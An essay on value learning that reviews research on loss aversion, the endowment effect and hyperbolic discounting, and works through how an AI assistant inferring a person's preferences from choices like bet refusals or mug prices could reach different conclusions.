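A system that learns from text could pick up the number from research papers without observing anyone's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave language models one of the three meta-analyses and then asked them to accept or reject bets. The loss aversion reported in the paper predicted the loss aversion in the models' answers, even though the papers describe it as a bias. The prompt told the models to rely only on the text, so some copying is unsurprising. But the models treated a description of how people choose as a guide to how to choose, and a value learner needs to avoid that error.

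### Who is loss averse?

An average lambda can also hide opposite biases in different people. Zeif and Yechiam point out that if one person counts losses double and another counts gains double, their lambdas are 2 and 0.5. The mean is 1.25, which looks like mild loss aversion even though the two biases are equal and opposite.

Such opposites seem to be common. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (*Looming Large or Seeming Small*, 2024) surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of the US population, with real money at stake. About half were loss tolerant, with a lambda below 1. In one sample of 1,000 people, 60% chose to take a 50-50 gamble to win $10 or lose $12 rather than get nothing. Only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh did. Economists who predicted the results were nearly right about the students, but they expected just 30% of the general public to gamble.

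Only 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, although the gamble is worth $7.50 on average. A taste for gambling alone therefore does not explain why the possibility of a loss failed to put people off. Earlier surveys could easily have missed this tolerance of losses. One gave a representative sample 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average, so nobody could show strong loss tolerance by accepting a bad bet.

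Chapman and colleagues also found that loss aversion is more common among people with high cognitive ability. This counts against the claim that it is an error. If loss aversion were a failure of reasoning, like a mistake in arithmetic, the best reasoners should show it least.

The finding doesn't prove that loss aversion is sensible, though, since clever people can share a mistake, particularly if their education encourages caution. Refusing the $10/$12 gamble isn't evidence of loss aversion, because the gamble loses a dollar on average and someone with a lambda of 1 would refuse it too. Chapman and colleagues provide stronger evidence by estimating each person's lambda from a series of choices adapted to that person's earlier answers. They interpret the estimates as showing that people of high and low ability both depart from the usual standard of rationality, but in opposite directions.

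Knowledge of a specific subject, by contrast, seems to reduce loss aversion. Mrkva and colleagues found that car buyers who knew more about an attribute such as fuel economy were less loss averse about that attribute, but not about others such as comfort. They think that people who know little about something have to construct their preferences on the spot, and that this increases loss aversion. If so, loss aversion comes at least partly from not knowing what one wants. Both findings can be true, because an intelligent person can know little about cars.

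Loss tolerance is harder to defend as harmless than loss aversion. Loss-tolerant people in the surveys were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a financial shock, and they had fewer financial assets. These are correlations, and money trouble might make people more willing to gamble rather than the reverse. A system that consistently treated a lambda of 1 as correct and any other value as bias would push about half of Americans towards taking more risks and the other half towards taking fewer.

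### Four explanations for a refusal

Suppose the woman turns down the $150/$100 gamble. Researchers have proposed several causes for refusals like hers, and each gives an assistant different reasons to respect or override her choice.

The most familiar explanation for refusing a bet is that losses hurt more than gains please. If losing $100 would feel almost twice as bad to someone as winning $100 would feel good, refusing the bet protects her from a real harm. The marketing researcher David Gal denies that people rate the pain of losing $10 as more intense than the pleasure of gaining it. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, disagrees with him about the feelings but notes that feelings and decisions are separate matters. A loss can hurt more than a gain pleases without making anyone refuse a bet.

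People may also overestimate how much losses will affect them, as research mentioned by Mrkva and colleagues suggests. Her lambda could then partly reflect what she values and partly a mistaken prediction of her feelings. If she chooses with a lambda of 1.955 but would experience losses with a lambda of 1.3, the gamble is worth +$10 to her and she is wrong to refuse it, although her dislike of losses is real.

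Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, favours inertia over loss aversion as an explanation for why people refuse bets. He observes that someone who refuses a bet is also keeping things as they are. He argues that people need a motive to act and that their preferences are often fuzzy, so they do nothing when neither option is clearly better. To test this, he asked people to imagine owning a quarter minted in one city and being able to swap it for a quarter minted in another. They preferred to keep the one they had, although swapping would have cost them nothing.

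Gal and Derek Rucker extended the argument in a 2018 review, *The Loss of Loss Aversion*. They distinguished a strong claim that losses outweigh gains as a general principle, a weak claim that they do so on balance, and a contextual claim that it depends on the situation. They defended only the contextual claim. Their evidence includes experiments in which participants chose between a certain $0 and an even chance to win or lose $10, with neither option as the default. Participants showed little loss aversion unless the stakes were large.

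Collins finds the coin experiment unconvincing because even a trivial swap takes some effort, and in other research a payment of five cents was enough to make people trade. Inertia also does not easily explain why stakes matter. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, found that 52% of participants preferred a sure $0 to an even bet of about $3, but 78% did when the bet was about $30. Mrkva and colleagues add that the inertia account predicts more loss aversion among experienced people, because experience should give them a more firmly established status quo, but the researchers found less.

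Inertia probably accounts for part of measured loss aversion. When Zeif and Yechiam replaced "accept or reject" with a choice between two described options in the small-stakes task, the average lambda fell from 1.00 to 0.84.

Another explanation, based on attention, is that people considering a gamble tend to think of the loss first and give the most weight to whatever they think of first. Prompting them to think about gains first reduces loss aversion. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) covers a wider group of framing effects and reports that changing the order of people's thoughts cut the effect on choice from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39. This reduction is large, but it doesn't show which order leads to the right answer, so someone who accepts a gamble after listing the attractions of winning has not necessarily corrected a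 mistake.

According to a separate theory, loss attention, people concentrate and try harder when they might lose something, but they don't give losses more weight than equal gains. This could explain why losses affect behaviour even in experiments where people are happy to take bets with equal chances of winning or losing the same amount.

Finally, caution about losses can sensibly protect against ruin. Chen modelled an agent that cares only about money, values every dollar equally and plans perfectly, but faces a catastrophe from which it can't recover. In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain gain of 1 and a gamble with a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but whenever the agent is within 30 units of catastrophe, it takes the certain gain because one loss would cause the catastrophe.

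Chen measures the asymmetry by dividing the drop in long-run prospects after a loss by the rise after a win. If wins and losses are the same size, the ratio far from catastrophe is 1/z, where z is the solution between 0 and 1 of:

d × [pz + (1 − p)/z] = 1

Here p is the chance of winning and d is the weight on the next period relative to the current one. With p = 0.65 and d = 0.95, z is about 0.467 and the ratio is 2.14, close to the well-known estimate of 2.25, even though the agent has no special dislike of losses.

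The agent is less like a loss-averse person than its ratio of 2.14 suggests, because it always takes the gamble when it is far from catastrophe, while a loss-averse person would still refuse some good bets. Chen says the ratio is not an estimate of the psychological lambda and does not offer the model as an explanation of human behaviour. A guard against ruin can't directly explain refusals of small bets, because a $12 loss would ruin very few people. It could be a good explanation for someone who has $150 in the bank and rent due on Friday.

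The model also produces the opposite behaviour when every option loses money on average. An agent near catastrophe then gambles, because only a win can delay it. An observer who ignored the agent's circumstances might conclude that it was loss averse in one setting and reckless in the other, even though its reward function was the same in both.

The four explanations put the extra weight on losses in different places:

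| Cause of the refusal | Where the extra weight belongs | What would support this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Losses hurt more | Reward function | Losses feel as bad as she expected |
| Inertia | Behavioural model | She accepts when both options require action |
| Attention to losses | Behavioural model | Her answer changes with the order of her thoughts |
| Guard against ruin | Neither: the risk is in her circumstances | She accepts once she has more savings |

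The last row matters because debates about values and mistakes tend to leave it out. If the woman is guarding against ruin, an assistant should check her bank balance instead of correcting her or assuming that she will always dislike losses.

### What three learners conclude

Suppose three learners watch her refuse the $150/$100 gamble. One does not account for loss aversion and explains caution only by curved utility, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less the richer a person is. This standard economic explanation is plausible for large sums, but Matthew Rabin showed with his calibration theorem that it leads to absurd conclusions for small ones.

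The reasoning is short enough to work through for this gamble. Assume that she would refuse it at any level of wealth:

1. Because she refuses, winning $150 must add no more utility than losing $100 removes.
2. Because the curve flattens, every dollar of the gain is worth at least as much as a dollar at the top of the range, where she is $150 richer. Every dollar of the loss is worth at most as much as a dollar at the bottom, where she is $100 poorer.
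3. So 150 top dollars are worth no more than 100 bottom dollars. The value of a dollar falls by at least a third over a range of $250.
4. The same is true at every level of wealth, so it falls by another third over the next $250, and so on.

Let a dollar at her current wealth be worth 1. Then no prize, however large, can add more than

250 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 750

while a loss of $600 removes at least

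250 × 1 + 250 × 1.5 + 100 × 2.25 = 850.

The learner must conclude that the person would refuse a coin toss that lost her $600 on tails, even if it paid her a billion dollars on heads. An assistant acting on this conclusion would turn down almost any opportunity with a serious chance of a moderate loss.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that she would refuse at any level of wealth, since the learner has seen her refuse at only one. The learner could fit that refusal with a utility curve that bends sharply at her current wealth and is nearly straight elsewhere. But if she then wins $1,000 and still refuses such gambles, the learner has to move the bend to her new level of wealth. A bend that moves with her wealth is loss aversion around a reference point, so the learner's model would now include the loss aversion that its designers left out.

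The second learner treats lambda as part of her values. If it infers a lambda of 1.955, the gamble is worth −22.75 to her, and it refuses on her behalf. If someone had already entered her in the gamble, the learner would spend up to $11.64 of her money to get her out, because the fee is a loss too and 1.955 × 11.64 is about 22.75. This makes sense if losses hurt her that much. Otherwise, the learner is spending her money to avoid a gamble that would earn her $25 on average.

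The third learner also infers a lambda of 1.955 but treats her loss aversion as a mistake, so it values the gamble at +25 and accepts. As with the refused coin toss, watching more of her choices won't show which of these two learners is right.

### A hundred tosses

Suppose the same gamble comes up 100 times, and she will see only the total. If she wins W times, her total is 250W − 10,000 dollars. On average she gains $2,500, and she loses money only if she wins fewer than 40 times, which has about a 1.8% chance of happening.

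This changes the second learner's answer completely. Lambda now applies only to an overall loss, because a losing toss usually just reduces a large gain. She has a 1.8% chance of an overall loss, and her average loss is about $10 when all other outcomes count as zero. Lambda's extra weight on losses lowers the average payoff by about $10, so the bundle is worth about +$2,490 to her. If she feels every toss separately, the same 100 gambles are worth 100 × −22.75, or −$2,275.

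A learner that models her choices with curved utility alone refuses the bundle of 100 tosses as well as the single toss. If she would refuse the gamble at any level of wealth, she would refuse the last toss whatever had happened in the first 99. The same reasoning then rules out the 99th toss, and so on back to the first, so adding more tosses never makes the bundle acceptable.

| Learner | One toss | 100 tosses, each felt separately | 100 tosses, only the total counts |
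|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility only | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Lambda is a value | Refuses (−22.75) | Refuses (−2,275) | Accepts (about +2,490) |
| Lambda is a mistake | Accepts (+25) | Accepts (+2,500) | Accepts (+2,500) |

Even if lambda is a value, an assistant therefore also needs to know over what period she adds up her gains and losses, and it can't learn that from her refusal of a single toss. If she refuses every toss offered one at a time but accepts all 100 together, her lambda might be a real preference and her mistake might be looking at each toss in isolation. Or she may care about both the total and the bad moments along the way.

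Bundling doesn't remove the risk of ruin, either. If she has only $500 and must stop when it runs out, losing the first five tosses ends the series. The chance of that alone is 1 in 32, or about 3.1%, higher than the 1.8% chance of finishing behind when she can play all 100. An assistant that looked only at the final total would miss this risk.

How often the assistant reports to her also matters. If it plays all 100 tosses and tells her only the total, she will probably never feel a loss, whereas if it messaged her after each toss, she would feel about 50. So even the second learner, which declines a single toss to spare her feelings, could accept the whole series if it reported only the total and she had enough savings to cover a bad run.

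## The endowment effect

Loss aversion is also the standard explanation for the endowment effect, because selling something means losing it. Researchers measure the effect by comparing two prices. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give a thing up, and willingness to pay (WTP) is the most they would pay to get it. Under standard economic theory, the two should be almost equal for anything cheap. But in laboratory experiments with mugs, chocolate bars and lottery tickets, WTA is roughly two to four times WTP, according to *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity*. A value learner that sees both prices has two conflicting estimates of what the thing is worth to one person.

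### The mug experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). In its first experiment, half of a class of 44 Cornell students received a coffee mug that cost $6 in the campus bookstore. Owners marked whether they would sell at each price on a list, and the other students marked whether they would buy. Who got a mug depended only on where students sat, so owners and non-owners should have valued the mugs about equally, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. No more than four did in any of the four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that.

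The same students had already traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for a stated amount of cash. Buyers and sellers of tokens gave matching prices. Over the first four experiments, trading volume was 91% of the predicted level for tokens but only 31% for mugs and other goods. Confusing forms and the effort of trading are therefore unlikely to explain the low volume for goods, since both were the same for tokens.

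Two later experiments added a third group, the choosers. They received no mug, and for each price they said whether they would rather have a mug or the money. The median prices were:

| Participants | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia, with price tags on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

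Sellers and choosers face the same two outcomes, a mug or the money, so sellers' higher prices can't be explained by the gift having made them richer. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people are reluctant to sell but hardly reluctant to buy. The first row supports this well. In the second row, though, choosers valued the mug at 75% more than buyers would pay, so buyers' reluctance to part with money probably contributed too.

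The effect also appears when no money is involved. Knetsch gave one class mugs and another class chocolate bars, then let the students trade for the other item. In the mug class, 89% kept the mug, but only 10% of the chocolate class traded for one. In a third class, where students chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

Kahneman and colleagues called the effect a fundamental characteristic of preferences rather than a mistake. If they are right, a mug is worth more to someone once she owns it, and a learner should respect the $7.12 asking price. But an owner might ask for a high price for other reasons.

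### Attachment and bargaining habit

Suppose two people each own an old mug and refuse to sell it for less than $7. One of them inherited the mug from her father. The other would be happy with $3, but he always asks for more than he expects to get. Only her price reflects how much she values the mug, but a learner that sees just the prices can't tell the two cases apart. It would help to offer each of them an identical mug and a dollar in exchange, which he would accept and she would refuse.

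Sentimental attachment can't explain the results of the mug experiments, because the owners had only just received their mugs. Kahneman and colleagues called this an "instant endowment effect". Their impression from informal pilot tests was that the effect was more consistent when people physically held the object than when they only had a right to receive it later. Perhaps people quickly come to like a thing more because it is theirs. If that liking lasts, selling the mug for $5 could deprive the owner of something that choosers didn't foresee. If it fades by the time she gets home, her high price was a poor guide to how much she would benefit from keeping the mug. We can't tell from the prices alone how long the liking lasts.

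Bargaining habit is a better candidate. Sellers often gain by overstating what they would accept, and they may do so out of habit even when it can't help them. Kahneman and colleagues agreed that a gap produced this way would be a mistake, and they tried to rule it out by drawing the price at random. Suppose a mug is worth $3.50 to its owner but she asks for $5. If the random price is $4, she keeps the mug instead of getting $4. Her answer can't raise the price, so exaggerating can only hurt her. The median seller still asked for $5.75, and the median buyer offered $2.25.

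The token markets are also evidence against a general habit of haggling. But people might fall back on bargaining habits only when they are unsure what a thing is worth. The token markets can't rule this out, because a token's value is printed on the form, while a student has to work out what a mug is worth to her.

### Misunderstanding the procedure

When the price is random, participants do best by stating their true value, but they may not understand why. *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) tested whether this confusion caused the gap between WTA and WTP. Plott and Zeiler combined precautions that earlier experimenters had mostly used separately, including anonymity, a pricing method that rewards honesty, and extensive training. The gap for mugs disappeared with these precautions and returned when they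 used the older procedure.

If confusion produces the gap, the higher price doesn't reflect what people value, and a learner should use the price they give once they understand the task. But the new procedure changed more than people's understanding. A commenter on the post *Is the Endowment Effect Real?* objected that buyers also had mugs in front of them, so they might have felt like owners. The commenter also thought the 14 paid practice rounds that most participants went through might have taught them to overcome a real effect. Plott and Zeiler's results were similar without the practice rounds, which weakens the second objection but not the first.

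The practice rounds, which used lotteries, started another argument. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the lottery data from the original study showed a large and persistent gap. When they reran the experiment, they found no gap for mugs but a lasting one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that they had never claimed to remove every gap. They considered the lottery data contaminated because participants had no practice before these rounds and gave many irrational prices. Buyers and sellers also seemed to disagree about which outcomes were likely, in which case they were not pricing the same good.

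Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, then repeated the procedure and did find a gap for mugs. Even participants who never made a dominated choice (one that another option beats whatever happens) during practice showed the gap. A similar experiment with USB sticks gave the same result. Confusion may well widen the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it if the people who best understood the task show it too.

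### Experience and culture

John List's 2003 study at a sportscard show suggested that people lose the endowment effect as they gain trading experience. Lunn and Lunn (2014), in *What Can I Get For It?*, report that List found a smaller gap between selling and buying prices among dealers and concluded that the effect is a feature of inexperienced traders. If the effect is a mistake that experience corrects, a value learner should give more weight to experienced traders' prices.

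But dealers also hold cards to sell them, unlike collectors, and Kahneman and colleagues never expected an endowment effect for goods held for resale. A dealer's willingness to sell a card may therefore be weak evidence about a collector who wants to keep it. Repetition did not noticeably reduce the effect in the mug experiments, where prices hardly moved over four or five rounds, but a few minutes of trading is very little experience compared with a dealer's career.

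Another theory is that people feel a loss only when they give up something they expected to keep. That would explain the behavior of the dealers, who expect to sell. Lunn and Lunn note that experiments designed to change people's expectations have had ambiguous results.

In 2014, Apicella and colleagues looked for the effect among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Participants received one of two similar items and could swap it for the other. Hadza in remote camps swapped about as often as one would expect without an endowment effect, while those with more contact with markets and tourists tended to keep their first item. Market exposure went with a stronger effect among the Hadza but a weaker one among card traders. Both findings could be right, because living near a market is very different from trading for a living.

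The Hadza study makes it hard to treat the effect as a fixed part of human psychology, but it doesn't show that the higher price is a mistake, since people also learn from their culture to value privacy or a proper funeral. But a learner should be wary of applying an ownership premium measured in one society to another.

### Fear of a bad deal

In 2012, Weaver and Frederick proposed that people care about the deal as well as the object. Someone who would get only $3 worth of use from a mug may still refuse $4 for it if she knows shops charge $6, because selling at $4 feels like being cheated. Buyers similarly dislike overpaying.

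This probably explains part of the gap, but owners in the mug experiments did not insist on the shop price. The median owner of a $6 mug would sell it for $5.25, and the median owner of a pen with a $3.98 price tag wanted between $1.75 and $2.50. The owners may have been thinking of second-hand prices.

If a seller asks more for a mug because she fears a bad deal, the higher price reflects a value of a kind, since a bad deal can upset her. But that value concerns the terms of the sale, not the mug. An assistant could respond by finding out what mugs sell for. If $5 turned out to be a good price, she would no longer object, whereas the woman with her father's mug would still refuse.

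Lunn and Lunn have a related theory in which people behave as if more offers will follow. A seller then asks what she can get for the mug, as well as what it is worth to her. Let c be the cost of waiting for another offer, and F(y) the probability that an offer is y or less. Her lowest acceptable price, a, solves:

c = ∫ₐ^∞ (1 − F(y)) dy

The right-hand side is the expected amount by which the next offer beats a, counting offers below a as no improvement. She holds out until this amount is no more than the cost of waiting.

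For example, suppose she thinks any offer from $0 to $10 is equally likely and that waiting costs her 45 cents. The equation becomes (10 − a)²/20 = 0.45, so a = 7. A buyer with the same beliefs about sellers' prices solves b²/20 = 0.45 and pays at most $3. Someone who values the mug at $3.50 would therefore ask for $7 as a seller and offer $3 as a buyer. Different assumptions would give different prices, so the resemblance to the mug experiments is not evidence for the theory, but the example shows that a gap of this size can arise without loss aversion.

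The theory's predictions about individuals provide better evidence. Because the asking price depends on the offers people expect, sellers who value an object least should ask for the largest multiple of its value to them. Buyers who value it most should offer the smallest fraction of its value to them. Lunn and Lunn found both patterns in data from seven published experiments, whereas simple loss aversion predicts the same multiple for everyone.

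On this theory, WTA is a negotiating position that makes sense in ordinary markets but backfires in an experiment with a single round. The chooser's price would then be the best measure of value, and a learner that relied on the asking price would mistake an opening offer for what the item is worth to the seller.

### Does loss aversion explain the gap?

Loss aversion makes predictions that researchers can test separately. In a simple version of the theory, an object is worth an amount of money G to someone choosing between receiving the object and receiving money. Losses count λ times as much as gains, so a seller wants λG, and a buyer who feels the payment as a loss offers G/λ.

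Loss aversion predicts that people will pay more to keep a thing than to acquire it. Losing an object would lower its owner's utility by λG, and paying a price p would lower it by λp, so she should pay up to G to keep the object. That is λ times what she would pay to get it. If she doesn't feel payments as losses, she should pay up to λG to keep it and up to G to get it, so the ratio is again λ.

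Gal and Rucker call this kind of test the retention paradigm. They found that people were not generally willing to pay more to keep a thing than to get it, and they used this result to argue against loss aversion. It fits Gal's view that inertia produces the usual gap, since keeping and acquiring both require a payment here. The result is not decisive, because an owner told to pay to keep her mug may stop thinking of it as hers, or may resent the demand and offer little.

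Loss aversion also predicts that people with a higher lambda will have a larger gap, since the formulas above give WTA/WTP = λ². Chapman, Dean and colleagues tested this in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023), using representative samples totalling 4,000 US adults. Each person gave a buying and a selling price for the same lottery tickets. Tickets made the test fairer than mugs would have, because people might feel differently about losing a mug and losing money.

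The endowment effect was clear, since on average people would sell a ticket for 90% of its expected value but would pay only 68% to buy one. But the ratio of the two prices was almost unrelated to two measures of loss aversion, with coefficients of −0.03 and −0.07. With a third measure, more loss-averse people had a smaller gap, when the prediction was a larger one. Students and people with very high IQ scores showed some signs of the predicted link. Chapman and colleagues mention a German study that found the link for a physical object, but another German study, with a representative sample, did not find it.

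One theory that fits these results is that people are unsure what a thing is worth and act cautiously. Someone who thinks a mug might be worth anything from $3 to $7 to her will sell only at the top of that range and buy only at the bottom. Neither price is then her true value, and a learner that had to pick a single number would be more certain about her preferences than she is.

The survey also found that WTA and WTP were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.11 after correction for measurement error. Between 15% and 30% of people offered more for a ticket than they would sell it for. A learner that has seen only someone's selling prices therefore can't work out what she would pay by dividing them by the average ratio of WTA to WTP.

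### One mug and two prices

Suppose a student would give the median prices from the first row of the mug table: $7.12 as a seller, $2.87 as a buyer and $3.12 as a chooser. Her assistant has all three prices. It may have to respond to a $5 offer for her mug or, if she has no mug, decide whether to buy her one for $5.

| What the assistant trusts | She owns a mug and gets a $5 offer | She has no mug and could buy one for $5 |
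|---|---|---|
| WTA ($7.12) | Keeps it | Buys it |
| WTP ($2.87) | Sells it | Does not buy |
| Chooser's price ($3.12) | Sells it | Does not buy |
| WTA if she owns one, WTP if she doesn't | Keeps it | Does not buy |

If the mug is worth $7.12 to her, selling it costs her $2.12. If it is worth $3.12, keeping it costs her $1.88. These losses are small, but they grow in proportion to the price when the assistant is selling a house.

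If the assistant trusts WTA in the last column, it pays $5 for a mug she would never have bought at that price. As with the Bordeaux, her later behaviour would then seem to confirm the assistant's choice, since she would refuse to sell the mug for less than $7.12. If an assistant gave Knetsch's students either mugs or chocolate, it would conclude that most people prefer whichever one it had handed out.

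The chooser's price avoids this problem because it comes from someone who owns neither option. It also leaves little room for haggling. But using it assumes that ownership adds nothing worth protecting. Although that is right for the man who always asks for too much, it is badly wrong for the woman with her father's mug, because a chooser would value it only as an old mug.

The assistant in the last row behaves as the student would. Nobody can take her money by trading back and forth with it, because it sells for at least $7.12 and buys for at most $2.87. But it makes no trades at prices in between, even when one would benefit her.

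An assistant gets into trouble if it has both prices and applies them at the wrong moments. Suppose it treats a mug as hers as soon as it is in her online shopping basket, and as gone as soon as it is listed for sale:

1. A mug is in her basket at $6. The assistant thinks that losing it would cost her $7.12, so it pays.
2. It later lists the mug for sale. It now values the mug at $2.87, so it accepts an offer of $4.
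3. She has no mug again and is $2 poorer. The next mug goes into the basket.

Ten rounds cost her $20. A trader who understood the rule could charge just under $7.12 and pay just over $2.87, making almost $4.25 each round, although the student herself would refuse both trades.

Any single fixed price prevents this, even a wrong one, because the assistant then never buys above that price or sells below it. Averaging WTA and WTP, for instance, gives about $5, but she would not name that price as a seller, a buyer or a chooser. An assistant that keeps both prices has to know when she begins to think of the mug as hers, and in the experiments people began to think this way almost as soon as they received a mug.

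## Hyperbolic discounting: whether it is a mistake

Under hyperbolic discounting, people's choices depend on how soon the rewards arrive. Someone may plan to wait an extra day for $110 rather than take $100, then take the $100 once it is available immediately. Economists have traditionally called this irrational, but some explanations make part of the pattern sensible. An assistant that manages someone's savings or calendar needs to know which part.

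### Three ways to discount

A discount function, D(t), is the weight a person gives to a reward t months away, compared with the same reward now. Economists mostly use three:

Exponential: D(t) = δ^t

Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = b × δ^t for any later date

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1, and k sets how steeply the hyperbolic curve falls. The present-bias factor, b, lowers the value of everything that isn't immediate. Economists usually write it as β, which is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann formula.

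Under exponential discounting, every extra month of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the first month removes half, but the eleventh removes only a twelfth of what is left. Suppose a woman with this curve can have 10 or, a month later, 15:

| When she chooses | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with the 10 available today | 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10 |
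| Today, with the 10 due in month 10 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 | 15 |
| In month 10, with the 10 available at once | 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10 |

The change between the last two rows is a preference reversal. An exponential discounter who halves a reward's value for each month of delay never reverses her preference, because the 15 is always worth three quarters as much to her as the 10.

A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with b = 0.6 and δ = 1 does reverse her preference. Ten months ahead, she values the two payments at 6 and 9 and plans to wait, but on the day the first is due, she values them at 10 and 9 and takes the 10. She changes her mind only when the 10 is immediately available, while the hyperbolic discounter changes hers in month 9, a month before it is due. If an assistant offered to lock in their plans two weeks before the first payment, it would reach the quasi-hyperbolic discounter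 before she changed her mind but the hyperbolic discounter after she had changed hers.

### Declining impatience is not yet inconsistency

The last row of the table assumes that in ten months she will still discount from the present with k = 1. Researchers have often made this assumption without testing it. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) describes the psychologist George Ainslie's finding that many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. The usual conclusion is that these people will want to change their minds in three months. But Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, noted that all the experiments he knew of had questioned people at only one point in time.

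Ten years later, Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran an experiment that went back and asked again. It compared each student's answers to three questions:

A. Today: $100 now, or how much in a week?

B. Today: $100 in four weeks, or how much in five?

C. Four weeks later: $100 now, or how much in a week?

If A and B match, the student's preferences are stationary, meaning that only the gap between the two dates matters. If A and C match, they are time invariant, because she gives the same answer to the same question whenever she is asked. If B and C match, they are time consistent, because she still wants what she planned. Any two of these properties imply the third. So if her answers to A and B differ, we can be sure that she is time inconsistent only if her answers to A and C match.

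Halevy ran the main experiment in weekly economics tutorials, so that collecting a later payment took no extra effort. The 117 students fell into five groups:

| Answers that matched | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 35% |
| Only B and C (consistent but not stationary) | 15 | 13% |
| Only A and B (stationary but inconsistent) | 25 | 21% |
| Only A and C (time invariant but inconsistent) | 12 | 10% |
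| None | 24 | 21% |

About 48% of the students were time consistent, or 60% if answers a dollar apart count as matching. Only three of the 117 were, like the woman in the first table, equally impatient for immediate money on both dates and more patient for distant money. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became more impatient than they had planned and 24 became more patient, a split that is not significantly different from an even one.

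Some students were probably short of cash on one of the dates. Of the 25 who took every immediate payment on one of their $100 lists, only four gave the same answers on both dates. A learner given only their choices could wrongly attribute the effects of a cash shortage to weak self-control.

There is also little reason to call a failure of stationarity a mistake. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who likes a glass of wine occasionally but not every day. She had none yesterday and knows she will have some in nine days. She wants wine today but doesn't want it in ten days, and when that day comes she still won't want it. Her preferences aren't stationary, but she never departs from a plan.

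### How strong is present bias?

The largest body of comparable evidence comes from experiments in which people divide a budget of money or work between two dates at various exchange rates. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter b from 28 articles. They found that people are present biased on average, although researchers have somewhat over-reported the effect. Their 2019 working paper put the average b at about 0.95 overall and at 0.98 for money, which they could not distinguish from no bias.

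For effort, the average was 0.88, so an hour of work today feels like about 1.14 hours of work later. The average comes from only nine studies, and correcting for selective reporting raises it to between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the method.

Money is a poor test of present bias because people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Someone with savings or a credit card can take whichever payment is the better deal and spend when they like. People can't save or borrow effort in the same way. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger therefore had 102 people in Berkeley schedule tedious jobs over seven weeks (*Working Over Time*, 2013; final version 2015). The participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows of Tetris. A week before the first of two work dates, they divided the work between the dates, and on the first date they divided it again. They knew that one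 of their decisions would count.

When participants chose in advance, they gave the earlier date about 9% more work than when they chose on the day. The same people showed almost no present bias in choices about cash. Halevy objected that participants made the advance decisions in the laboratory and the later ones online, so the setting changed along with the timing. People may feel more industrious in a laboratory.

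More recent evidence suggests that these experiments may greatly understate the bias. In most of them, a computer picks one of many decisions to carry out, so someone who puts off work has only a small chance of getting the day off. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) asked people to divide 360 counting tasks between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. When each decision had a 10% chance of being carried out, b was about 0.90. In a group whose Wednesday decision was certain to be carried out, b was about 0.28, meaning that people weighted work today more than three times as heavily as the same work next week.

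This is one experiment, and the gap is surprisingly large. An older study that Reddinger describes found an effect in the same direction, though its payments were hypothetical. In it, 82% of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 39% did when each payment had a 50% chance of arriving. If certainty matters this much, a learner can't measure someone's present bias in one setting and apply the result everywhere.

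### Changing a plan for a good reason

Even when people drop their plans, they may have learned something in the meantime. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they unexpectedly got to choose again. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a consistent person could behave this way.

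Suppose that on 80% of days she prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of satisfaction. On the other 20% she already feels gorged and prefers the healthy one by 5. A week ahead, she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, so the healthy snack's expected advantage is:

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

Someone could order a healthy snack in advance and then switch four times out of five without making a mistake. Strack and Taubinsky prove, roughly, that such choices alone rule out time consistency only when someone prefers one option in advance and is certain to prefer the other on the day. Researchers rarely see such a complete reversal.

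A better test is to ask how much she would pay for the healthy snack, using something whose value to her doesn't depend on hunger, such as money she will receive much later. In the example, she would pay the equivalent of 0.2 in advance. On the day, her price is −1 or 5, which also averages 0.2. A lower average on the day would be evidence of present bias. A learner that only counts how often she switches would wrongly infer present bias in this example.

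### Paying to be held to a plan

Commitment devices give more direct evidence that people reject their own impatience. Someone who puts savings where she can't reach them until December apparently expects to want the money sooner and wants to stop herself from taking it. A consistent person has no reason to restrict herself this way, and Strack and Taubinsky accept that choosing a commitment rules out the kind of consistency they study.

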